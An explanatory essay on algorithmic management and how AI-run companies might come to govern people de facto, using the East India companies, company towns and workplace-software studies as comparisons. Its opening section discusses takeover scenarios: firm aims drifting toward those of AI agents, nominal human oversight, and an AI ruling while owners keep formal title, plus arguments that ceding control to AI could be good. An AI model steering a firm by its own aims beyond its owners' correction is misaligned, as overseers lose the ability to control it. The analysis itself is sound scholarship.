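# Algorithmic management, AI-run firms and the corporate route to de facto governance

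## How a company run by AI could come to govern

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's work, such as instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. A supermarket program that schedules workers' shifts is a common example. In an AI-run firm, AI makes most of the day-to-day decisions for the whole company. If such a company came to dominate a market, or ran something that governments could not do without, it might end up governing people who never voted for it. Either the company's owners or the AI itself might hold that power.

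The AI that runs such companies is mostly made up of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions over many steps. An agent told to keep an office kitchen stocked with coffee, for example, would compare prices, place the order and chase a late delivery. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes the typical agent as a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) with tools, memory and multi-step reasoning, working under limited human oversight. In an AI-run firm, agents make most daily decisions, whoever owns it. At an online T-shirt shop, they might pick the designs, set the prices and answer complaints, while the owner checks the bank balance once a month. Companies have tried this on a small scale. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) opens with a trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine.

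Delegation means giving a person or a system authority to decide while keeping the formal right to take it back, as when a café owner lets the shift manager order the milk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people delegate all the time and ordinarily keep ways to change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. Oversight is nominal when the right to step in exists only on paper. A supervisor who must approve six hundred refunds an hour has six seconds for each and in practice approves whatever the software proposes.

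Governance here means making rules for a group of people and getting people to follow them. Governments do this under a legal mandate. De facto governance happens without one, when people cannot in practice avoid the rules. For example, a potter who sells nearly everything through one online marketplace has to follow its returns policy, and if the marketplace closes her account, she loses her living without a court hearing the case. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) reports that media-law scholars already treat platforms' rule over their users as a form of governance. De facto governance is a matter of degree, because some rules are easier to avoid than others. A café also has rules, but customers who dislike them can go to another café.

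### Who may overrule whom in a company

The law treats a company as a legal person, separate from the people behind it. Under American law, according to the textbook chapter *Corporate Powers and Management*, a company can, among other things, sue and be sued in its own name, own land, make contracts and borrow money. Its owners normally have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If an incorporated bakery fails while owing its flour supplier $50,000, the supplier can claim against the bakery's ovens and cash but not the owners' houses.

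Three groups share authority over a company. Shareholders own it, directors sit on a board that manages it or supervises its management, and officers, such as the chief executive, run it from day to day. In Delaware, for example, where many large American companies register, the *General Corporation Law* places a company's business under its board unless the statute or the company's founding document provides otherwise. Shareholders therefore cannot order the company to drop a supplier or raise wages. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching texts for law students, says that shareholders do not run the business, contrary to common belief, and that their rights to oversee it are weak.

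Shareholders can replace the board. Holders of a majority of the voting shares may remove directors with or without cause, although they usually need cause if directors serve staggered terms. Some major transactions also require shareholders' consent, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care. The board or the company's bylaws set the terms on which officers hold their posts, and officers instruct employees. Software has no rank in this hierarchy, and whoever has authority over a task may legally switch off the program that does it.

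The Delaware statute requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, so an AI cannot sit on the board. But the statute requires only that the business be run "by or under the direction of" the board, and it fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. This protection was written with human-made reports in mind, and it is less clear how it applies when an AI wrote the analysis and an officer merely passed it on. A board could meet every quarter, read summaries prepared by an AI, and approve what the AI proposed, formally complying with the law while deciding very little. The duty of care limits this to some extent, but it is hard to say where the limit lies when the AI's advice has usually been good.

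### Five links from supervision to rule

A company that starts by using software to plan shifts could become something like a government in five steps. Each step adds a different kind of power, and the company can stop at any of them.

The route to governance starts with software that supervises workers. Such software, which is already common, helps determine people's hours, pace and pay. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about fifteen uses, from allocating schedules to sanctioning poor performance. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures are higher because the definition is broad, and many of the tools involve no AI. Among managers who used them, the most common worry, raised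 by 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. However, a program that times warehouse tasks according to a manager's rules cannot change suppliers or open a branch, and a firm could supervise everyone by software while people still ran the business.

When AI runs a company's operations, it handles purchasing, pricing, hiring or dealings with customers, so its decisions directly affect people outside the firm. *Regulating AI Agents* stresses this because much regulation assumes that an AI system affects the world only through a human user. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects AI's work to grow in stages, from emails and paperwork to supervising whole departments and supply chains too complex for any human to manage. Humans could still decide what the company is for. For example, a shipping line could let agents route every container while its directors decide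 whether to carry weapons.

AI sets a firm's direction once it chooses the aims as well as the means, deciding which markets to enter, what to build and what to give up for growth. This could happen without any announcement, simply because a board has stopped turning proposals down. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives a reason to expect the aims of AI-managed companies, which it calls A-corps, to drift towards those of their managers. Badly organised A-corps waste their resources, lose to competitors and run out of money and computing power. The survivors are those that pursue a coherent set of goals, and these will generally be the goals of the AI agents at the top. This is a theoretical prediction about the long run, and it is partly reassuring, because fines can influence a company that needs resources. The prediction also doesn't cover company size, and a T-shirt shop that takes its whole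 strategy from an AI would still face competitors.

A firm can come to govern de facto when it dominates a market or a service, because outsiders can no longer avoid its rules by going elsewhere. This does not require AI, since the Dutch East India Company ruled territory with clerks and soldiers. The state can still regulate, tax or break up a dominant company. A firm that sold nearly all of a country's wedding dresses, for example, would have almost no power over the government, despite its great power over dressmakers.

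The last link is state dependence, where a government cannot replace a firm's service quickly enough to do without it. If one company ran the systems that pay pensions or guide air defences, ministers would hesitate to punish it, and the government, the only outside body able to overrule the company, would have lost much of its freedom to act. A serious objection comes from Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which considers who might become a de facto world government after building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. It ranks a private company as the least likely candidate, behind a single government or a group of them, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company does and can take it over by force. That reasoning holds best where officials could seize the company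 and keep its service running. If seizure would stop the pensions, it would badly harm the government too. Even so, governments rely on single suppliers for many things and still write the laws. A supplier begins to govern only if it can use its position to impose terms that the state would otherwise refuse.

These steps can also happen in a different order. A company managed by people may already dominate its market and serve governments that cannot switch to another supplier before it starts delegating decisions to AI. It is then uncertain who will exercise the power the company already has.

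### Owners, AI or no one

Suppose all five links were in place. One test of who rules is what would happen if the owners tried to change the company's course.

If they succeed, the owners rule through AI, and its obedience may be what endangers everyone else. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its models, warns that AI could remove a check on illegitimate power. People who seized power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and these "many hands" could refuse. AI could do their work instead. The group in control may also be very small. Forethought expects a privately built AGI to answer by default either to the chief executive or to the company's governance structure, and it warns that a chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them,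 or start ignoring them. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise argues that the real power belongs to the corporation that builds, configures and sells a model rather than to the model itself.

If the owners cannot control the company because it follows the AI's aims, the AI rules while they keep formal title. They still vote their shares and collect dividends, much as a constitutional monarch signs laws that ministers have written. They might not understand the AI's decisions well enough to object, or they might find that removing it would ruin the business. An AI that rules in this sense could make good or bad decisions. It could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers or owners did not intend, or it could be well-meaning and competent.

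It is also possible that no one would be in control. Each agent does its narrow job, each firm responds to its rivals, and no one plans the result. This is a central worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The term means a loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover. The paper argues that firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to firms that cede control, even if no AI seeks power. This outcome is sometimes hard to distinguish from rule by AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, describes people as passengers in an economy that eludes human management, and then concludes that effective control would lie with AIs.

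The likelihood of each outcome is disputed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. It argues that the few who control the leading companies and states would have strong reasons to coordinate and, if researchers had solved alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), truthful AI advisers to warn them. The notes put the disempowerment of all humans under aligned AI at about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though this is a guess made after a couple of days' reading. The main disagreement is over whether competition could overpower even those few.

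### Lawful steps, disputed destination

A company run by AI could come to govern through a series of software licences, board resolutions and public contracts. Each can be lawful, and every party can have a good reason to sign. No single agreement looks like the moment to object, whereas a coup breaks the constitution, usually on a day people can name afterwards, and in a treaty governments knowingly give up powers in a text that parliaments can read and reject. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that individually reasonable handovers can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives.

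This is an awkward case for the usual ideas of legitimate power. Under Anthropic's document, the legitimacy of a bid for power depends on whether the process is fair, whether the power stays subject to checks such as elections and courts, and whether the action is open. Building better products counts as a fair process. A company could act fairly at every step and still end up with power that no election or court effectively checks. Anthropic accepts that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, or may not account for highly capable AI. A firm's decision to adopt AI may also not be fully voluntary. If all its competitors have handed their pricing to AI, the firm is legally free to refuse to do the same, but refusing may ruin it.

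Some writers think control by AI could be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that aligned AI could do better on each count, and that refusing to hand over control to it could be a grave mistake. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, defends a different corporate path, in which companies would develop AGI within a framework that governments define, with stronger corporate governance and shareholders in many countries. His proposal concerns who should own and supervise the developers, and does not require an AI to run them. Forethought prefers a government-led project, because corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for controlling political power, and because a company's largest shareholders are probably a small fraction of society.

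Another objection applies even to an AI that governs well. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* warns that improving people's lives does not give a system the right to rule them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a similar problem, drawing on two political philosophers. John Rawls held that rulers must be able to justify their use of power with reasons that all citizens can follow, but a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might reason in ways that no citizen could follow. Jürgen Habermas held that legitimate law must come from discussion among free and equal citizens, and a superintelligent ruler fails that test even if it explains itself clearly.

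A defender of stewardship can reply that people may choose to delegate, as they do to central banks or surgeons, and that this choice confers some authority. The reply is much stronger if people can also change their minds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of meaningful influence that people have no realistic means of ever reversing. By that definition, a company whose AI ran half the economy would not have permanently disempowered anyone as long as the public could still transfer the work to someone else through a legislature or a court.

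## Companies that governed people and territory before software

Companies ruled people long before software could make decisions. The Dutch and English East India Companies, both founded to trade in Asian goods, fought wars, ran courts and collected taxes in Asia. Chartered companies with these powers are called company-states. On a much smaller scale, American mining and manufacturing firms owned whole towns and made the rules in them. These cases show how governments ended corporate rule and, because people made all the decisions, how it worked without AI.

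### The Dutch company

The Dutch East India Company (VOC) was formed in 1602, when the States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, united several companies competing for the Asian trade under one charter. The charter, translated by Reynders and Gerritsen (2009) in *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*, barred anyone else from sailing from the Netherlands past the Cape of Good Hope or through the Strait of Magellan for twenty-one years, on pain of losing ship and cargo. Within that area the company could make contracts with rulers in the name of the States General, build forts, appoint governors and judges, and keep troops. According to *The Rise of the Company-State*, these sovereign powers come from a single article, the thirty-fifth, which sits among clauses on how to organise the business.

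The States General kept some control. Governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty to the state as well as to the company, and the company had to submit their appointments for approval. Officers could take grievances to the States General, which also decided important questions when the directors could not agree. But the state could not use the company's ships, cannon or ammunition without the company's consent.

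These controls were weak in Asia, because a ship took roughly eight months to reach Java and officials there acted first and reported later. The charter provided for forts built by contract with local rulers, but in 1619 the governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, took the port of Jayakarta by force. On the site he built Batavia, the company's Asian capital and today's Jakarta. Two years later he completed the conquest of the Banda Islands, whose people had resisted selling their nutmeg only to the company. Of an estimated 15,000 islanders, about 14,000 died, fled or were enslaved.

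The Dutch state also came to need the company's armed ships in Europe. When the Dutch fleet met the English at Lowestoft in June 1665, four of its six ships with more than seventy guns belonged to the company. In return for reinforcing the fleet, the company had its charter extended to the end of 1700. The shareholders, who had less bargaining power, protested against the directors' management, but the government wanted a strong military presence in Asia, and the protests did not change how the company was run.

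A war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 left the company close to bankruptcy. The dependence reversed, and the company now needed public support. In 1786 the state gained a supervisory department inside the Amsterdam branch. French troops overthrew the old Dutch Republic in 1795. The new government replaced the directors with a committee in 1796, then dissolved the company on the last day of 1799 and took over its remaining possessions. The people of Java gained little from this. The constitution of 1798 treated the colonies as conquered countries that ranked below the motherland and ought to produce a profit, and the company's officials in Batavia stayed on and blocked reformers.

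### The English company and Parliament

The English East India Company's royal charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly but, according to the commentary on the *Charter of the East India Company*, not the explicit powers of war and diplomacy that its Dutch rival received two years later. In 1661 the Crown authorised it to make war on non-Christian rulers. Its greatest power, however, came from the Mughal emperor, who was in no position to refuse after losing a war to the company, whose troops had won the battles of Plassey (1757) and Buxar (1764). In 1765 he granted it the *diwani* of Bengal, the right to collect the revenues of a territory with tens of millions of inhabitants.

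Ministers in London soon relied on the money, and from 1767 the company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year. The payments lasted only a few years, because military costs rose, a famine killed millions in Bengal, and by 1772 the company could not meet its debts. Parliament lent it £1.4 million with conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general and council for Bengal and a royal court in Calcutta, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about governing India.

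Parliament then took away the company's trade and governing powers in stages over eighty-five years. Pitt's India Act of 1784 put a government board over its political and military decisions and left trade to the directors. The acts of 1793 and 1813 each renewed the company's hold on its territories for about twenty years, but the second opened most of the Indian trade to competitors. The act of 1833 ended the company's trading but let it keep governing India for the Crown until 1854. After the great rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown from 1 November 1858.

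It took so long partly because seizing the company was also dangerous. Whoever controlled it could hand out thousands of lucrative posts, and fear that politicians would use them to buy support helped defeat a more drastic bill in 1783. Fixed-term charters made the gradual approach possible, since the company had to ask Parliament for a new term every twenty years. An ordinary modern company needs no such renewal, because its legal existence normally has no end.

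### Company towns and *Marsh v. Alabama*

A company could also govern by owning the place where its workers lived, without soldiers or a royal grant. In an American company town, the employer was the landlord and often ran the shop and paid the police. A miner who went on strike could lose the family's house along with the job. In 1922–23, about half of the country's soft-coal miners lived in company-owned houses, and the share ranged from 9% in Illinois and Indiana to almost 80% in West Virginia. Such towns have since largely disappeared, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Marsh v. Alabama*.

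Those housing figures appear in a footnote to the US Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the leading case on whether constitutional rights apply in a company town. Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, belonged to the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation, which owned the houses, streets and sewers. The company paid a deputy sheriff to serve as the town's policeman. Otherwise the town looked like any other, and a stranger could not tell where the company's land began. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature near the post office when she learned that she needed a permit and would not get one. She refused to leave, the deputy arrested her, and the Alabama courts convicted her of trespass.

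If Chickasaw had been an ordinary municipality, the conviction would plainly have been unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court rejected, by five votes to three, Alabama's argument that a company may control people on its property as a homeowner controls guests. Justice Hugo Black wrote that "ownership does not always mean absolute dominion" and that the more an owner opens property to the public for his own advantage, the more the rights of its users limit his. He reasoned that if the townspeople had jointly owned every house and pavement, they could not have set up a town government with power to ban the leaflets, and he saw no reason why a single corporate owner should have that power. Justice Stanley Reed objected in dissent that the ruling let people stay on private land against the owner's will as long as they were there to spread their religion.

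The decision left most of the company's power intact. It stopped the state from punishing Marsh, but gave residents no vote on the managers, the rents or the rules. The majority accepted that, under Alabama law, the company could close the whole town to the public. In 1972 and 1976, the court refused to extend the ruling to shopping centres. Courts can therefore treat a private owner as a government, but they have done so only where the owner had taken on nearly everything a town does.

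### Property, coercion and private government

Black's comparison of the town with a home assumes that ownership can gradually become rule over people. The philosopher Morris Cohen had explained how two decades earlier in a lecture, *Property and Sovereignty* (Cohen, 1927). Roman law separated *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people, but Cohen argued that *dominium* brings a good deal of *imperium* with it. A property right holds against other people, and its core is the right to exclude them. People who need what the owner has must get the owner's consent, and the owner can set conditions. The feudal baron whose court came with his land is the obvious case, but Cohen thought modern owners had similar powers. When a court entitles a gas company to a 6% return, it gives the company a share of what other people will produce, which he likened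 to a power to tax.

Cohen did not think this condemned private property. He argued that people always need some form of government, so the law of property should face the same questions of justice as any other form of government. *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, a later reply, accepts that property is power over people but finds its relation to the state less simple. Owners tend to want the state's help against strangers, for example, but want it kept at a distance in their dealings with neighbours.

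In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), Robert Hale, who taught at Columbia University, asked what happens to someone who owns nothing and refuses to work for anyone. He must eat, but the law forbids him to take food that belongs to others. He can't grow his own food or make things to sell, because the land and machinery also have owners. No statute requires him to work in a factory, but property law leaves him to choose between an employer's terms and starvation. Hale called this coercion. He also used the word for the pressure that workers and customers can put on owners by withholding their labour and money, which limits what he called the owners' "governing power".

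Hale used "coercive" as a description and warned that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. The definition is so broad that it covers nearly everyone. A plumber who won't mend a pipe for free is coercing the householder under this definition, but nobody would say that the plumber governs. Hale's account therefore explains well where a company's power comes from but does little to show when that power has become a kind of rule.

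The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a narrower test in her lectures *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (Anderson 2015), which became the book *Private Government* in 2017. She says government exists wherever some people have authority to give others orders, backed by sanctions, in some part of their lives. A government is private to the people under it when they have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests, perhaps with narrow exceptions. By this test the Dutch company was a private government on Banda even though it answered in several ways to the States General, and the state that replaced it in Java was nearly as private to the Javanese.

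Anderson's target is the ordinary American workplace. Employers cannot imprison anyone, and their severest common punishment is dismissal, which she compares to exile. But their control can extend beyond work. In the early twentieth century the Ford Motor Company sent inspectors to workers' homes unannounced, and paid its five-dollar daily wage only to those who kept a clean house, ate properly and did not drink. Anderson accepts that firms need managers with open-ended authority, because nobody can write a contract that foresees every task. That explains why a foreman may move someone to another machine, but not why an employer should be able to dismiss a worker over a political opinion voiced at home. By her account, only about half of American workers have even partial legal protection against such dismissal. Her definition fits employees better than customers or suppliers, who do not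 usually take orders, although online platforms that make rules for independent sellers come close to fitting it.

### The freedom to leave

The main objection is that employees and customers can go elsewhere. Anderson takes her version of it from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who denied that a firm has any more authority than the parties to an ordinary market transaction. They argued that an employer can dismiss or sue a worker, just as a shopper can stop buying from a grocer or sue over bad food. To them, telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer which brand of tuna to hand over.

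Anderson replies that by this reasoning Mussolini was no dictator, since Italians could emigrate. A right to leave may give rulers a reason to restrain themselves, but they still rule those who stay. Short of firing workers, managers can also cut their pay or assign them the worst shifts. Workers who quit often lose more than those who are fired, because they forfeit unemployment insurance, while their managers keep their own jobs either way. Most people who leave one employer have to find another with much the same authority over them. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government‘*, Anderson's view is that exit is viable for only a small minority.

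The comparison with Mussolini is too strong for many jobs. A nurse in a city with five hospitals can change employer without changing country. Even if all five have the same legal authority, competition for nurses can make them use it more gently, which is an example of Hale's counter-pressure. This objection is much weaker for a coal town, where leaving meant giving up home and wages together, and it does not apply to Banda. Leaving can also become harder without any change in the company's formal powers, for instance when its last rival closes.

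### How far the history carries over

The East India companies were exceptional, since most merchants never governed anyone. *The Organization of the VOC* (Gaastra, 1992) calls the Dutch company undoubtedly the most successful trading company of its age. Unlike modern firms, the East India companies also had a grant of public power and an army. The English company commanded about 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century. A firm that dominates payments or cloud computing has to rely on courts and police to enforce its rights, so a government that does not depend on the firm can weaken it by withholding that help.

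The companies also ruled through people, whom others could recall, put on trial or bribe. Robert Clive, who won the Battle of Plassey for the English company, took a fortune from the Bengali nobleman he put on the throne. Parliament impeached Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, over his conduct in India, and the Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial. These checks protected Indians poorly, and bribery was often part of the abuse. But officials had careers, fortunes and reputations to lose, which gave people outside the company some influence over them.

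It is unclear what the equivalent would be for AI. In *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, Brakel (2026) doubts that a fine or the threat of being switched off would deter an AI as punishment deters a person. He adds that the Dutch company could act only as fast as its human officers, whereas an AI can run as thousands of copies. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, cited the Dutch company in 2026 to support "non-human corporations", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari answered that the result could be "not a company state, but an AI state" (The Irish Times, *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought*). AI might be easier to control than Coen was in one respect, provided its owners' oversight is more than nominal. Directors in Amsterdam waited more than a year for an answer to a letter, while the owners of an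 AI-run firm could read its records the same afternoon and replace the system if they disliked what they found.

Timing may be the more worrying difference. The Dutch and British states gained their first real hold over the companies when the companies ran short of money, and took them over fully after an invasion in the Dutch case and a rebellion in the British one. A government might never get such an opportunity with a firm that stayed solvent and kept its service running.

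## Software takes over the scheduling and supervision of workers, 2000s to 2026

The East India companies governed through officials and the company town through its deputy sheriff, but since the 2000s employers have passed more and more of a supervisor's work to software. They first used it to plan shifts in shops, and by 2026 they also used it to set the pace in warehouses, send drivers to passengers, suspend workers' accounts and interview job applicants. Software gives an employer no new legal authority over its workers, and Anderson would call that authority private government whether a foreman or a program exercised it. But the employer can use its authority more often and at lower cost, and a worker who wants to challenge a decision may find that nobody at the company made it.

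### From a forecast to a dismissal

Scheduling software for a shop first forecasts how many customers will come in each part of the day, using past sales, the season and perhaps the weather. It converts this forecast into hours of labour using a ratio the company has chosen, then assigns shifts to available employees with the right skills.

Suppose a garden centre divides Saturday into three four-hour blocks and expects 60, 120 and 90 customers. At 30 customers per worker, it needs two workers for the first block, four for the second and three for the third. On Friday evening the weather forecast changes to rain, and the scheduling software lowers the number of customers expected in the second block to 90. Three workers are enough for that block, so the software cancels one shift. At $15 an hour, the shop saves $60 in wages that the employee was due to earn, and the employee may already have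 booked a babysitter.

Garden centres have always lost customers to rain. Under a fixed rota, the owner bears that loss by paying four people to serve 90 customers. Late rescheduling moves the loss to the staff. If the software wrongly predicts rain and 120 customers come, the three remaining workers have to serve 40 each.

People at the company still choose the ratio. If a manager raised it from 30 to 40, the original forecast would call for two, three and three workers, or eight shifts instead of nine. Saturdays would become more tiring for the staff, though nobody had told them to work faster, and they might never learn why.

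Once a shift begins, other programs can track the work. A till counts the items a cashier scans per minute, and a driver's phone records every route and stop. Software compares these records with a target, or with other workers' results, and produces a score. A manager may read the score and decide how to respond, or the company may tie better shifts, warnings and dismissal directly to it. The records then feed into the next forecast. Many employers use only the first few of these steps.

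*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) sorts such practices into three functions that Richard Edwards had described in 1979. Direction means specifying what workers must do, in what order, by when and how accurately. Evaluation means reviewing their work to correct mistakes and identify poor performers. Discipline means punishing and rewarding them to get them to cooperate. The garden centre directs its staff through the forecast, the ratio and the rota, evaluates them through the till, and disciplines them by linking shifts to scores.

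According to the review, employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting what they can do and recommending what they should do, to evaluate them by recording and rating their work, and to discipline them by replacing and rewarding them. A food courier might experience all six methods in one evening. The app could hide the customer's address until the courier accepts the job, suggest a busier part of town, log the route, collect a rating at the door and pay a bonus for the tenth delivery. It could also give the work to someone else if the courier's rating fell too low.

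Employers had found substitutes for direct supervision before. Assembly lines set the pace of work without a foreman, and large companies later relied on job descriptions, written rules and promotion ladders. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms can be more comprehensive, instantaneous, interactive and opaque than either. Opacity matters most for anyone who wants to object. A factory worker could see how fast the belt was moving and a clerk could read the rulebook, but a courier may not know why the good jobs have stopped coming. The review also notes that most management research had looked at what employers gain from algorithms, such as better decisions and cheaper coordination. It does not deny those gains, but it treats the software as something employers and workers struggle over, with tactics that range from small individual workarounds to lawsuits.

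### From shop rotas to job interviews

Large retailers adopted demand-based scheduling in the 2000s. In 2007, for example, Walmart began moving many of its 1.3 million American workers from predictable shifts to shifts that followed the expected number of customers. The software mainly automated decisions about when people worked, while store managers still watched the staff and decided whom to keep.

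Warehouses went further because handheld scanners already recorded each item a worker picked. In a 2018 letter for a case before the US labour board, a lawyer for Amazon described a system that tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon said supervisors could override it. Both statements can be true, because a supervisor could have the power to stop a dismissal the software has prepared and still rarely use it.

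Ride-hailing companies manage drivers through a phone app that offers trips, sets fares, collects passengers' ratings and can lock drivers out. Most drivers never meet a supervisor. *Algorithmic Management*, a history of the concept, traces the research on it to a 2015 study by Lee and colleagues, who interviewed Uber and Lyft drivers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that drivers in about a dozen countries said they had accepted rides that felt unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. That risk was enough to make them accept the rides without a direct order from the software. Online marketplaces have similar power over independent sellers, whom they can rank and suspend.

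Ordinary employers now use many of the same tools. The OECD adoption rates given earlier count every firm that has at least one of the fifteen tools, so they don't show the large differences in how much firms use them. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had ten or more. Outside the United States, firms use software to instruct and monitor workers much more often than to evaluate or discipline them. In the four European countries, 69% of managers reported tools that instruct workers, 67% tools that monitor them and 35% tools that evaluate them. In Japan the figures were 25%, 32% and 11%. Tools that sanction poor performance were rarer in every country than tools that reward good performance, at 14% against 23% overall.

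About 60% of managers who used the tools said their own decisions had improved, which they credited to more information, greater speed and more freedom to decide. But 27% said they could not easily follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, though managers are the people workers would normally complain to.

Algorithmic management is more intense for platform workers, who find jobs through an app or website. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports a survey of almost 4,000 people in fifteen EU countries who do all their platform work online, for example as programmers, teachers or translators. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, ran the survey with the European Labour Authority. About 78% of the workers said a platform tracked their time, 67% that it monitored their communications and 53% that it recorded their screens or keystrokes. Roughly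 a third faced no sanctions linked to performance. More than 40% could receive warnings for poor work, and 20% to 27% worked through platforms that suspend or end accounts immediately.

Eurofound then grouped the workers by the mix of controls they faced. The largest group, 43%, worked under "comprehensive control", which combines heavy surveillance, rankings and points, little choice of tasks, and discipline based on performance. Another 14% had light monitoring and a good deal of freedom, much like traditional freelancers. Comprehensive control extended beyond simple, repetitive tasks to more than half of the software developers. Eurofound suggests that platforms do this by splitting professional work into small pieces that software can assign and check.

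These percentages do not describe all platform workers, because the survey used a convenience sample, meaning people the researchers could readily reach, and left out couriers and drivers, according to Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union*. The total number of platform workers is also unclear. Most news reports use the European Commission's figure of 43 million people in the EU, but a 2022 pilot survey by the EU's statistical office found that 3% of people aged 15 to 64 had done any platform work in the past year, which would be fewer than ten million. In another EU survey, only about a fifth of platform workers treated it as their main job. Many of the others can leave a bad platform more easily than the Alabama townspeople could leave Chickasaw.

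Hiring came later because an interview needs a conversation. Software had sorted CVs for years, but voice agents built on large language models can now ask questions and follow up on the answers. Other employers let applicants record their answers alone. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, describe how such recordings are replacing face-to-face interviews while AI is widely used to assess them, so that no person conducts the interview or judges the answers. An AI agent has also hired the staff at one small shop.

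### Effects on workers and firms

The software's effects on workers are hard to determine because the firms that adopt it differ from those that do not. A warehouse may install tracking because half its staff leave every year, and a researcher who compared it with a warehouse with lower turnover might blame the software for the departures. The most convincing studies avoid this problem by randomly choosing which people or workplaces get the software.

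*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a hiring experiment run with a recruitment company. Some 70,000 applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. They were applying for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, under 48 job postings, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). In every group, human recruiters read or listened to the interview, looked at a test score and decided whom to hire.

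Compared with interviews by humans, the AI's interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after thirty days, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Jabarian and Henkel calculate all three figures across all applicants. Because the number of people starting and the number still there after thirty days rose by similar proportions, people hired through the AI stayed about as often as people hired through humans. The company filled more jobs without a visible drop in retention, which is useful to the employer and to the extra applicants hired, but this is not evidence that the AI picked more loyal workers.

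Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, perhaps because it was easier to book, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Applicants found it less natural than a person, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of its interviews. Recruiters also needed roughly twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* attributes the improvement to the AI drawing out more of the information that matters for hiring. It is unclear how far this carries over to other jobs. Call centre work depends on talking well, so a spoken interview is close to a sample of the job, which may not be true for carpentry.

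A team that included Joan Williams, Susan Lambert and Saravanan Kesavan tested the effect of more predictable shifts at the clothing chain Gap in 2015 and 2016. They randomly assigned 19 of 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago to steadier start times and more consistent weekly shifts, and used the other nine for comparison. Median sales rose by 7% in the stores with stable schedules, and sales per hour of labour rose by 5%. A shop that saves $60 by cancelling one shift can therefore still lose money if it cancels shifts regularly. The experiment changed managers' scheduling practices, but a company could program its software to keep shifts stable just as easily as to match every dip in demand.

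The evidence on injuries is weaker. A US Senate committee reported in December 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and it cited an internal company study that linked injuries to the speed of work. Amazon rejected the report and said the internal study was flawed. Comparing Amazon with the industry average cannot separate the effect of rate tracking from the effects of the goods, the buildings or how carefully each company records injuries.

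*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) examined European employees in ordinary jobs whose work is tracked and coordinated by software. Some forms of this were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in the EU's central and eastern members. In western countries, job quality was generally no better or worse. The study suggests that labour institutions, such as unions and employment law, explain the difference. It measures associations, so the difference could also partly reflect the kinds of firm that adopt the software in each region. Still, if the same tools go with harder work in some countries and not in others, their effect probably depends a good deal on what employers are allowed to do with them.

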